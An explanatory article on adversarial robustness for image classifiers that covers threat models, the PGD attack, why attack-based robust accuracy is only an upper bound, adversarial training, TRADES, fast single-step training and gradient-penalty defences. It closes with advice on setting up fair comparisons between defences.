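# How to compare adversarial training fairly with regularisation-based defences, and what the comparisons show

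## Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that there are more than 3,000 papers on the subject, and that it is often unclear which of the proposed defences improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks fail.

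The benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ranks defended models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "ship", and on other data. Its undated project page lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. The best defended network on the page classifies 93.68% of the unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% when they are attacked within the same limit.

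Defences come in several families. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the network as it learns, and trains it on them. Regularisation-based defences add a penalty to the training loss, for instance on how steeply the loss rises when the pixels change. Architectural defences alter the design of the network. Published figures often do not show which defence gives the most robustness for the effort, because each figure depends on the attack as well as on the defence.

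### From pixels to the input gradient

A classifier takes an image x, which for CIFAR-10 is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and returns one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss then measures how little probability p_y the correct class y received. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it directly in terms of the logits:

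loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier with three classes assigns a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for frog. The probability of cat is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the cat logit fell until that probability was 0.40, the loss would rise to about 0.92.

Training uses the derivative of this loss with respect to the network's weights. An attack instead holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign of each derivative shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. Differentiating the formula above shows that a small step along the gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the other logits, with the most weight on whichever wrong class already has the highest probability.

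### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the model is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may aim for any misclassification (an untargeted attack) or for a particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Most comparisons of image classifiers count any error.

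Capabilities come down to how far the image may move. Write δ for the change to the image, f for the classifier and ε for the limit. Then x + δ is an adversarial example for an image x with correct label y if

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where argmax picks the class with the largest logit, and x + δ must still be a valid image. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change, and two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in other words ordinary distance.

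With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Croce and colleagues set ε in the ℓ∞ norm to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs at higher resolution. Their ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Each of the two CIFAR-10 limits allows changes that the other forbids. The ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255, which amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which is far more than 8/255. Robustness under one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other, and a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm and ε.

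The limits are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, but at 8/255 it sometimes changes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the altered images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of adversarial images no longer fit their original label, so a perfect score is not a sensible target at this ε. They also point to earlier work in which people were easier to fool with images made by attacking a robust network, so the bad labels may lower the measured accuracy of the strongest models more than that of weaker ones.

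A more basic complaint is that real attackers do not confine themselves to a small ball around a test image. Carlini and colleagues accept this but still defend the ℓp limits (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞). Robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail outside it too.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. A black-box attacker does not, and must either query the model or build adversarial examples on another network and hope that they also fool the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images. Under the same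 seven-step attack, its accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker had white-box access, 64.2% when the examples were built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were built on a copy without any defence. Comparisons of defences use the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

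### The PGD attack, step by step

Most comparisons start from projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ limit, Mądry and colleagues repeat this update:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(input gradient at x^t) )

Here x^t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each nonzero gradient entry with +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel value moves up or down by exactly α. Values with a zero gradient don't change. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss, because it performs gradient descent on the negative of the loss. For an ℓ2 limit, the step follows the direction of the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

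Suppose the cat picture has just three pixel values, 100, 50 and 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, and that ε = 8 and α = 5. All the numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Pixel values | Input gradient | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 50, 200 | 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.41 |
| After step 1 | 105, 45, 205 | 0.04, −0.02, −0.01 | 1.6, 1.4, 0.0 | 0.70 |
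| After step 2 | 108, 42, 200 | not needed | 1.3, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.93 |

In the first step the signs are plus, minus, plus, so the values move to 105, 45 and 205. All three are within 8 of their starting values, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The classifier still predicts "cat", but by a small margin. The third gradient entry then changes sign, because a network's loss is not linear, and the second step moves the values to 110, 40 and 200. The first two are now 10 away from the original, so the projection returns them to 108 and 42. The logit for dog is now higher than the logit for cat, so the attack has found an adversarial example. If the attack had stopped after one step, the image would have counted as robust.

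Mądry and colleagues started their attack from a random point inside the permitted region. For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 and a step size of 2, with seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and it can be measured by counting. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation δ. It is generally infeasible to compute for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that with ℓp limits the computation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method can complete it in polynomial time in the worst case.

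So researchers report something else under the name of robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks they tried. This can differ from the true value in one direction only. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the model and check. A failed attack produces nothing. Perhaps no adversarial example exists within ε, or perhaps one exists and the search missed it, and the reported figure credits the defence in both cases:

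robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed

The last term is never negative, so robust accuracy is an upper bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same gap in terms of loss. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the average worst-case loss within ε minus the average loss that the attack achieves. They also point out that loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with more images, whereas loss under attack is biased in the defence's favour. Adding images does not remove this bias, and an error bar that reflects only the size of the test set does not account for it.

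Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy, so the same model scores lower as the attack improves. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. In a worked example on the RobustBench project page, one model classifies 58% of 50 images correctly under a plain PGD attack, but only 52% under two stronger variants of PGD run one after the other. The plain attack therefore failed on at least three images that can be attacked successfully.

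Running several attacks helps if an image counts as robust only when the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If one attack breaks the first three of ten images and another breaks the third, fourth and fifth, robust accuracy is 70% under each attack alone but 50% under both. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting especially for comparing defences, because it rules out verdicts such as "A is better against one attack, B against the other".

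The upper bound is a more serious problem when comparing two models than when evaluating one, because the attack may miss a larger share of the vulnerable images on one model than on the other. Suppose models A and B each classify 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, and for each model, 350 of those 850 have adversarial examples within ε. Both have a true robust accuracy of 50%. The same attack is then run on both. On A, the input gradients guide the attack well, and it breaks 340 of the 350 vulnerable images. On B, the gradients mislead the attack, a condition known as gradient masking, and it breaks only 210. The measured robust accuracy is 51% for A and 64% for B, a 13-point gap even though the two models are equally robust. B could even score higher while being less robust. If it had 450 vulnerable images and the attack still broke 60% of them, its measured robust accuracy would be 58%,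 but its true robust accuracy would be 40%.

A stronger attack has reversed the ranking of real defences. Uesato and colleagues re-examined PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, and compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Under the original style of evaluation, PixelDefend had 75% robust accuracy and adversarial training had 47%. Their stronger attack, which estimates the gradient of the loss from repeated queries instead of computing it directly, reduced PixelDefend to below 10% and barely changed the result for adversarial training.

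Certified methods prove for a given image that no change within ε alters the prediction. This gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy, though often one far below the true value. If B's certified accuracy were higher than A's attack-based accuracy, that would show that B is more robust on those test images. Two attack-based figures are not enough to show this, and the evidence for B then depends on how thoroughly B was attacked.

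A fair comparison of defences has four requirements. The models must share the same threat model, training data and, as far as the defence permits, network. Extra data alone gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy, according to Croce and colleagues. The a­mount of computation used for training must also match. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an iteration of the common ten-step adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so a defence that needs less could use the difference for longer training or a bigger network. Every model must be tested against strong standard attacks, including at least AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein propose as the minimal test for any new defence. Each defence must also be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence. According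 to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), the robustness of 13 defences had been overestimated even though they were published after researchers had issued guidelines for such evaluations.

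## How adversarial training, regularisation and architectural defences work

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. It does not limit the loss on nearby images, so a network can fit its training set very well and still misclassify some image within ε of almost every training image.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the attacker into the training objective. For each image, they replace the ordinary loss with the highest loss that any permitted change can produce:

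minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; w) ]

Here w stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is training. If the whole expression came close to zero, hardly any permitted change could fool the network on its training images. PGD stands in for the exact inner maximum. For each batch of images, training then runs as follows:

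1. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original.
2. Run K steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the weights once to reduce it, treating the changes δ as fixed.

The weight update in the last step ignores the fact that the worst δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient computed at the worst δ also gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, because real networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. However, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during their training runs, which suggests that the update works in practice.

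They also checked whether one run of PGD is representative. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it ended at many different places with very similar losses. This supports using a single run per image during training. As they acknowledge, isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. The result is also not evidence about networks whose gradients mislead PGD.

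Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. On MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset, small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images. A robust decision boundary has to avoid a whole region around each image, which takes a more complicated function. A comparison on a small network can therefore put adversarial training at a disadvantage.

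### TRADES

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a variant that makes this trade-off adjustable. The method is based on splitting robust error, the error on attacked images, into the sum of two parts. Natural error occurs when the classifier misclassifies the unaltered image, and boundary error occurs when it classifies that image correctly but a decision boundary lies within ε.

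Their toy example shows how much natural and robust error can differ. The inputs are points on the line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets half the points wrong, but no attacker can change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%.

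TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second term uses D to measure how much the predictions for x and x′ differ. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) write D as the Kullback-Leibler divergence in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The label y does not appear in the second term, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

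PGD still runs inside the training loop, but it increases D instead of the loss against the label. D has its minimum, zero, at x′ = x, so the gradient there is zero and PGD would never move from there. The algorithm therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first step.

The weight 1/λ, which later papers call β, sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness in TRADES. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Another defence can therefore look better or worse than TRADES depending on the weight used in the comparison.

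### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the inner search, so an obvious way to reduce it is to take one step instead of many, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training on FGSM examples had a poor reputation. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and was not robust to PGD.

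Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training with a small change, starting from a random point within ε before taking one step of size α and projecting the result back into the permitted region. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under PGD. The random start raised PGD accuracy to 44.0%, and a step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. With a step of 16/255 it was 0.0% again, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

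*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a network during FGSM training and found that the collapse was abrupt. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring the run with FGSM alone would have seen the best result so far and missed the loss of robustness.

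FGSM uses the gradient at the original image and assumes that it holds across the whole permitted region. Before the collapse this was nearly true, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. But a network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become robust throughout the region, or it can bend the loss surface near each image so that the FGSM step leads somewhere harmless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with what they call gradient alignment:

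gradient alignment = average of cos( input gradient at x, input gradient at x + η )

where η is a random change within ε. The value is 1 if the loss is linear in the region, and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. It dropped sharply at the collapse.

Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it may expose the network to more varied examples, since plain FGSM only reaches the corners of the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing the examples from ten-step PGD training into the corners. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to be essential. They argue instead that a random start followed by projection makes the average change shorter, and that the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. Without a random start,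 FGSM with the step cut to 7/255 reached 45.4%, close to the 45.6% they measured with one (both with early stopping). Their account also fits the failure at 16/255, because a step of 2ε pushes every pixel value to its limit wherever it started, which makes the change as long as possible.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that successful single-step training depends on recovering from collapses. In its main experiment, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and kept its robustness, whereas training with the random start alone failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns what triggers a collapse rather than what happens afterwards. A random start does not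 reliably prevent collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it worked up to ε = 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

Their remedy, GradAlign, keeps FGSM training and adds a penalty that shrinks as gradient alignment, the cosine above, approaches 1. Bending the loss surface now raises the training loss, so training no longer favours it.

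Multi-step training can fail in a related way. Li and colleagues trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, several times with identical settings and different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so the less robust network scored higher under PGD. The problem was most common when β, the weight on the robustness term of the loss, was low. With β = 1 it appeared in all ten runs at each combination of batch size and learning rate they tried, while with β = 6 it appeared in at most one run in ten. They trace it to the robustness term itself, where the search pushes two predictions apart and training pulls them together, so a network can satisfy the term by making the search fail.

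### Penalising the input gradient

Regularisation-based defences try to get robustness without the inner search. The usual argument begins with a first-order expansion of the loss. Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small change δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_N·δ_N

An ℓ∞ attacker may choose each δ_i freely between −ε and +ε. The term g_i·δ_i is then largest when δ_i has the full size ε and the same sign as g_i, which makes it ε·|g_i|. Adding these up gives

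max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε·(|g_1| + … + |g_N|) = loss(x) + ε·‖g‖_1

When the attacker is limited in the ℓ∞ norm, the damage depends on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For an ℓ2 attacker, the best δ points along g, and the damage is ε·‖g‖_2. In general, the penalty uses the dual of the attacker's norm.

The choice of norm makes a large difference in high dimensions. Suppose two input gradients for a CIFAR-10 image both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but the first has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, while all 3,072 entries of the second are about 0.018. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both. The ℓ1 norm, however, is 1 for the first and about 55 for the second, so an ℓ∞ attacker can do about 55 times as much damage with the second. An ℓ2 penalty is therefore the wrong one to use in a test against ℓ∞ attacks.

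In the invented three-pixel cat picture from the PGD example, the approximation became less accurate farther from x. The picture's loss was 0.41, and its input gradient was 0.03, −0.02, 0.01, with an ℓ1 norm of 0.06. After the first PGD step, which moved each value by 5, the expansion predicts a loss of 0.41 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.71, and the actual loss was 0.70. After the second step, the total change was 8, −8, 0. The expansion predicts a loss of 0.81 for this change, but the actual loss was 0.93. A penalty on the gradient at x does not directly reduce this error.

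The calculation also links the penalty to single-step training, because the δ that maximises the linear approximation is the FGSM step. If the loss were linear within ε, training on FGSM examples would minimise the same quantity as training on the ordinary loss plus ε·‖g‖_1. The methods differ only because real losses curve. FGSM training measures the true loss at a corner of the region, whereas the penalty estimates that loss from the value and slope at the original image.

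Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, use almost exactly this formula:

λ_CE · loss(x, y) + λ_GN · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖_1

Their networks receive pixel values divided by σ = 0.225, so a change of ε in the image changes the network's input by ε/σ. If both weights were 1, the expression would be the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss. They set λ_CE to 0.8 and λ_GN to 1.2, which puts extra weight on the penalty.

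The penalty contains a derivative, and training requires differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights. The standard method is double backpropagation. One backward pass computes g from the loss while the software records the computation. A second pass differentiates through that record to find how each weight affects ‖g‖_1. This takes more computation than ordinary training, but it involves no search and no altered images.

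Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used it on ImageNet, so the objection was not permanent.) Their method takes a unit vector d along the input gradient and a small distance h, and compares the loss at two points:

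‖g‖_2² ≈ ( (loss(x + h·d) − loss(x)) / h )²

An ordinary backward pass finds d, which the algorithm then treats as a constant. A second pass differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, d is sign(g)/√N instead. The difference then approximates ‖g‖_1/√N, and the penalty weight can absorb the constant factor.

The square comes from a different assumption about the attacker. With a hard limit of ε on the size of the change, the first-order damage is ε times the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman instead let the attacker make a change δ of any size, but subtract ‖δ‖²/(2τ) from the damage, where τ is a constant. The attacker's best net gain is then τ/2 times the squared gradient norm. Squaring penalises images with steep gradients more heavily, so the squared and unsquared versions are different defences even at the same average strength.

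Finlay and Oberman also worked out when small gradients do imply robustness. Let ℓ_0 be a value of the loss below which the classifier is always right. For cross-entropy, log 2 ≈ 0.69 works, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the linear prediction within ε. No adversarial example exists within ε of x if

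ℓ_0 − loss(x) > ε·‖g‖* + ω(ε)

where ‖g‖* is the gradient's dual norm. The left-hand side is the loss gap. So the inequality asks for a large loss gap, a small gradient and a small linearisation error. For the cat picture the gap is 0.28. Even if its loss were perfectly linear, the inequality would guarantee safety only up to ε = 0.28/0.06, or about 4.7 steps of the 0-to-255 scale.

A small input gradient does not guarantee robustness. Suppose someone multiplies every logit of a trained network by 10. All predictions stay the same, so all adversarial examples still work. But the cat picture's logits go from 2, 1, 0 to 20, 10, 0, the probability of cat rises to 0.99995, and the input gradient shrinks by a factor of several hundred. The loss gap grows, and so does the linearisation error, because the loss is now almost flat near the image and rises steeply close to the decision boundary. This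 is why researchers distrust defences whose only evidence is small gradients.

The inequality would prove robustness if anyone could compute ω(ε). For real networks, Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling, and they report that the resulting bound fails on some test images. The bound shows what a penalty should achieve, but it does not certify that a given network achieved it. They argue that their finite difference helps with the linearisation error. The difference includes any curvature between x and x + h·d, so training reduces some of that curvature along with the gradient. With h = 0.01, however, it covers only a short stretch in one direction.

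### Penalising the Jacobian, curvature and non-linearity

Other penalties control different parts of the same inequality. Jacobian regularisation penalises the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies their Jacobian by 10, so it no longer lowers the penalty. Dividing the logits by 10 does lower the penalty and leaves the predictions unchanged, but it moves the probabilities towards equality and closes the loss gap. Finlay and Oberman describe this effect in one form of defensive distillation, an early defence that changed the scale of the logits.

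Curvature regularisation, or CURE, penalises how quickly the input gradient changes near the image. Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, directly penalises the largest error in the linear prediction within the permitted region. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, CURE uses the point that FGSM reaches, while LLR searches for the worst point with an iterative method that takes about as much computation as PGD training.

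Input-gradient, Jacobian, curvature and local-linearity penalties are often grouped together as methods that dispense with the inner maximisation, as in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026). The description fits the first two, but local-linearity regularisation (LLR) replaces the search for the highest loss with a search for the largest linearisation error. A claim that regularisation needs less computation because it avoids an inner loop therefore does not apply to LLR.

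Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align its class gradients (the derivatives of one class's logit) with the edges in the image, which penalises the gradient's direction but not its length. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, well below adversarial training but far above the 0% of an undefended network. Johnson and Rim do not use input gradients. They use the units active in a forward pass to find directions in which the network is sensitive, then penalise its response along them. They have tested this only on MNIST and for small changes.

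### Changing the network

Whether a gradient penalty works well depends on the network's activation function, which transforms the output of each unit. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar overall shape, but their slopes change smoothly.

A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. Johnson and Rim write a simple one, leaving out constant terms, as a product of matrices:

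F = W_L · Σ_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · Σ_1 · W_1

The W matrices hold the weights. Each Σ has a 1 on its diagonal for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Within one piece, F is constant, so the slope of each logit is constant too. When the image crosses into the next piece, a unit switches on or off and the slopes change abruptly.

This is a problem for double backpropagation. Changing the weights affects the input gradient both through the W matrices and by switching units on and off. The switches are steps, whose derivative is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined, so double backpropagation treats the Σ matrices as fixed. The update may be right for the current pattern of active units and wrong once that pattern changes. With a smooth activation, each unit's slope changes gradually, and the update includes the effect of that change.

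Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the ReLUs in a pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with GeLUs. The replacement alone reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each version briefly before applying the defences. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and the GeLU network 30.0%. With adversarial training, the same change raised accuracy by only about one point. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also fell to 16.9% with the gradient penalty, which suggests that it failed to fit the objective, rather than fitting it and remaining vulnerable.

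The experiment isolates the activation function well, but only for one penalty strength and one training recipe. ReLU networks can benefit from gradient penalties under other conditions. Finlay and Oberman reported substantial robustness for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, though before AutoAttack existed. The robustness may be partly due to their finite difference, which compares the loss at two separate points and so can register a unit that switches between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may also have caused earlier failures. Even their smooth networks broke down without a very low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. A weak result for a gradient penalty may therefore reflect the activation function or the optimiser more than the penalty.

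Some architectural defences are meant to give robustness without adversarial training. In multi-resolution ensembling, the network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers, using a rule that stops any one prediction from dominating. A pattern that fools the network at one resolution is supposed to blur away at another. However, an attacker can optimise a single change against all the resolutions at once, and an attack written for this defence later removed most of its apparent robustness.

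The k-winners-take-all design replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0 and k is 2, the next layer receives 5.0, 3.0, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the image that raises 2.9 to 3.1 turns this into 5.0, 0, 3.1 and 0. The network's output jumps, and such jumps occur throughout the input space. The input gradient is therefore a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away, so PGD has difficulty finding adversarial examples even when they exist. Smooth activations, by contrast, make the gradient a better guide for both training and attacks.

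### Penalties that replace adversarial training and penalties added to it

The word "regularisation" covers methods that have little in common. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues label both TRADES and an earlier penalty on the input gradient as "regularization". TRADES scored 56.6% under 20-step PGD and the gradient penalty scored 0%, so an average over the category would be meaningless. Li and colleagues call TRADES an adversarial training method, which is also accurate because it runs PGD on every batch.

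A penalty can replace adversarial training or be added to it, and a comparison tests something different in each case. A gradient penalty on unaltered images replaces adversarial training, so comparing it with PGD training tests whether a network can become robust without seeing adversarial examples. GradAlign is added to FGSM training, so comparing it with plain FGSM training tests whether the penalty prevents collapse. A good result in that comparison is not evidence that penalties can work without adversarial training.

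The same applies to two further methods in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares forms of adversarial training that need less compute. NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions around an image, and ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear. Pan and Yao classify ELLE as output-consistency regularisation in one list and as gradient regularisation in another, so even specialists do not use these labels consistently. ELLE and LLR control much the same property, but they fall on opposite sides of the division because LLR is an alternative to adversarial training, while ELLE stabilises it.

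| Role | Method | What the penalty controls | Search for a change to the image during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces adversarial training | Input-gradient penalty | Slope of the loss at the unaltered image | None |
| Replaces adversarial training | Jacobian penalty | Slopes of all the outputs | None |
| Replaces adversarial training | CURE | Change in the input gradient near the image | One FGSM step |
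| Replaces adversarial training | LLR | Largest departure of the loss from linearity | Several steps |
| Added to adversarial training | TRADES | Difference between predictions for the original and altered image | Several steps of PGD |
| Added to adversarial training | GradAlign | Angle between input gradients at the image and at a random nearby point | One FGSM step, for the training example |
| Added to adversarial training | NuAT | Inconsistent predictions near the image | One step, for the training example |
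| Added to adversarial training | ELLE | Departure of the loss from linearity | One step, for the training example |

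## Setting up the comparison before training

The first step is to choose a baseline, which is PGD training if the penalty replaces adversarial training. If the penalty is added to adversarial training, the baseline is the same training without the penalty and with nothing else changed.

That last condition is easy to break, because researchers often introduce a penalty together with other changes. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) introduces AR-AT, which is PGD training with an added penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the original and the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer network, reached 41.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with a plain version of the penalty. Giving original and attacked images separate batch normalisation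 layers, which rescale a layer's outputs using averages over the batch, raised accuracy to 47.3%, and changing the penalty itself as well raised it to 48.0%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the normalisation layers, but without the intermediate run a reader would credit it all to the new penalty.

Both defences must also target the norm that the test uses. The training ε may differ from the test ε because it sets how strong the defence is. Waseda and colleagues trained networks at values from 4/255 to 9/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. The test ε must be identical for both defences, down to the rounding. The original TRADES code used 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

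Clean accuracy, like robust accuracy, is not comparable across threat models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images when trained for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and 3.5 points less when trained for ℓ2 changes of 0.5.

### The network and its starting weights

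If two defences are tested on different networks, the one on the larger network will usually look better. Even when both use the same network, the penalty has to be tuned for that network, because its best strength varies from one network to another. Waseda and colleagues found that on the smaller ResNet-18, AR-AT worked best with a penalty weight of 30, which gave 52.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 50.1% with a weight of 100. On WideResNet-34-10, the weight of 100 was better, giving 52.2% against 49.7% with 30. Someone who tuned the penalty on one network and reused the weight on the other would lose two points or more, and might conclude that the defence doesn't suit the second network.

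Activation functions are harder to equalise. In the ImageNet experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, replacing ReLU with GeLU helped a gradient penalty enormously and adversarial training very little. On CIFAR-10, GeLU can even hurt adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached 53.6% accuracy under PGD-10 with ReLU, 52.2% with GeLU and 54.3% with Softplus, another smooth function. Using ReLU for both defences therefore puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, and using GeLU for both can do the same to adversarial training. If only the penalty gets the smooth activation, the effect of the defence can't be separated from that of the activation. Training both defences with both activations takes four runs instead of two, but it shows which defence is better on a given network and which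 is better when each has the network that suits it.

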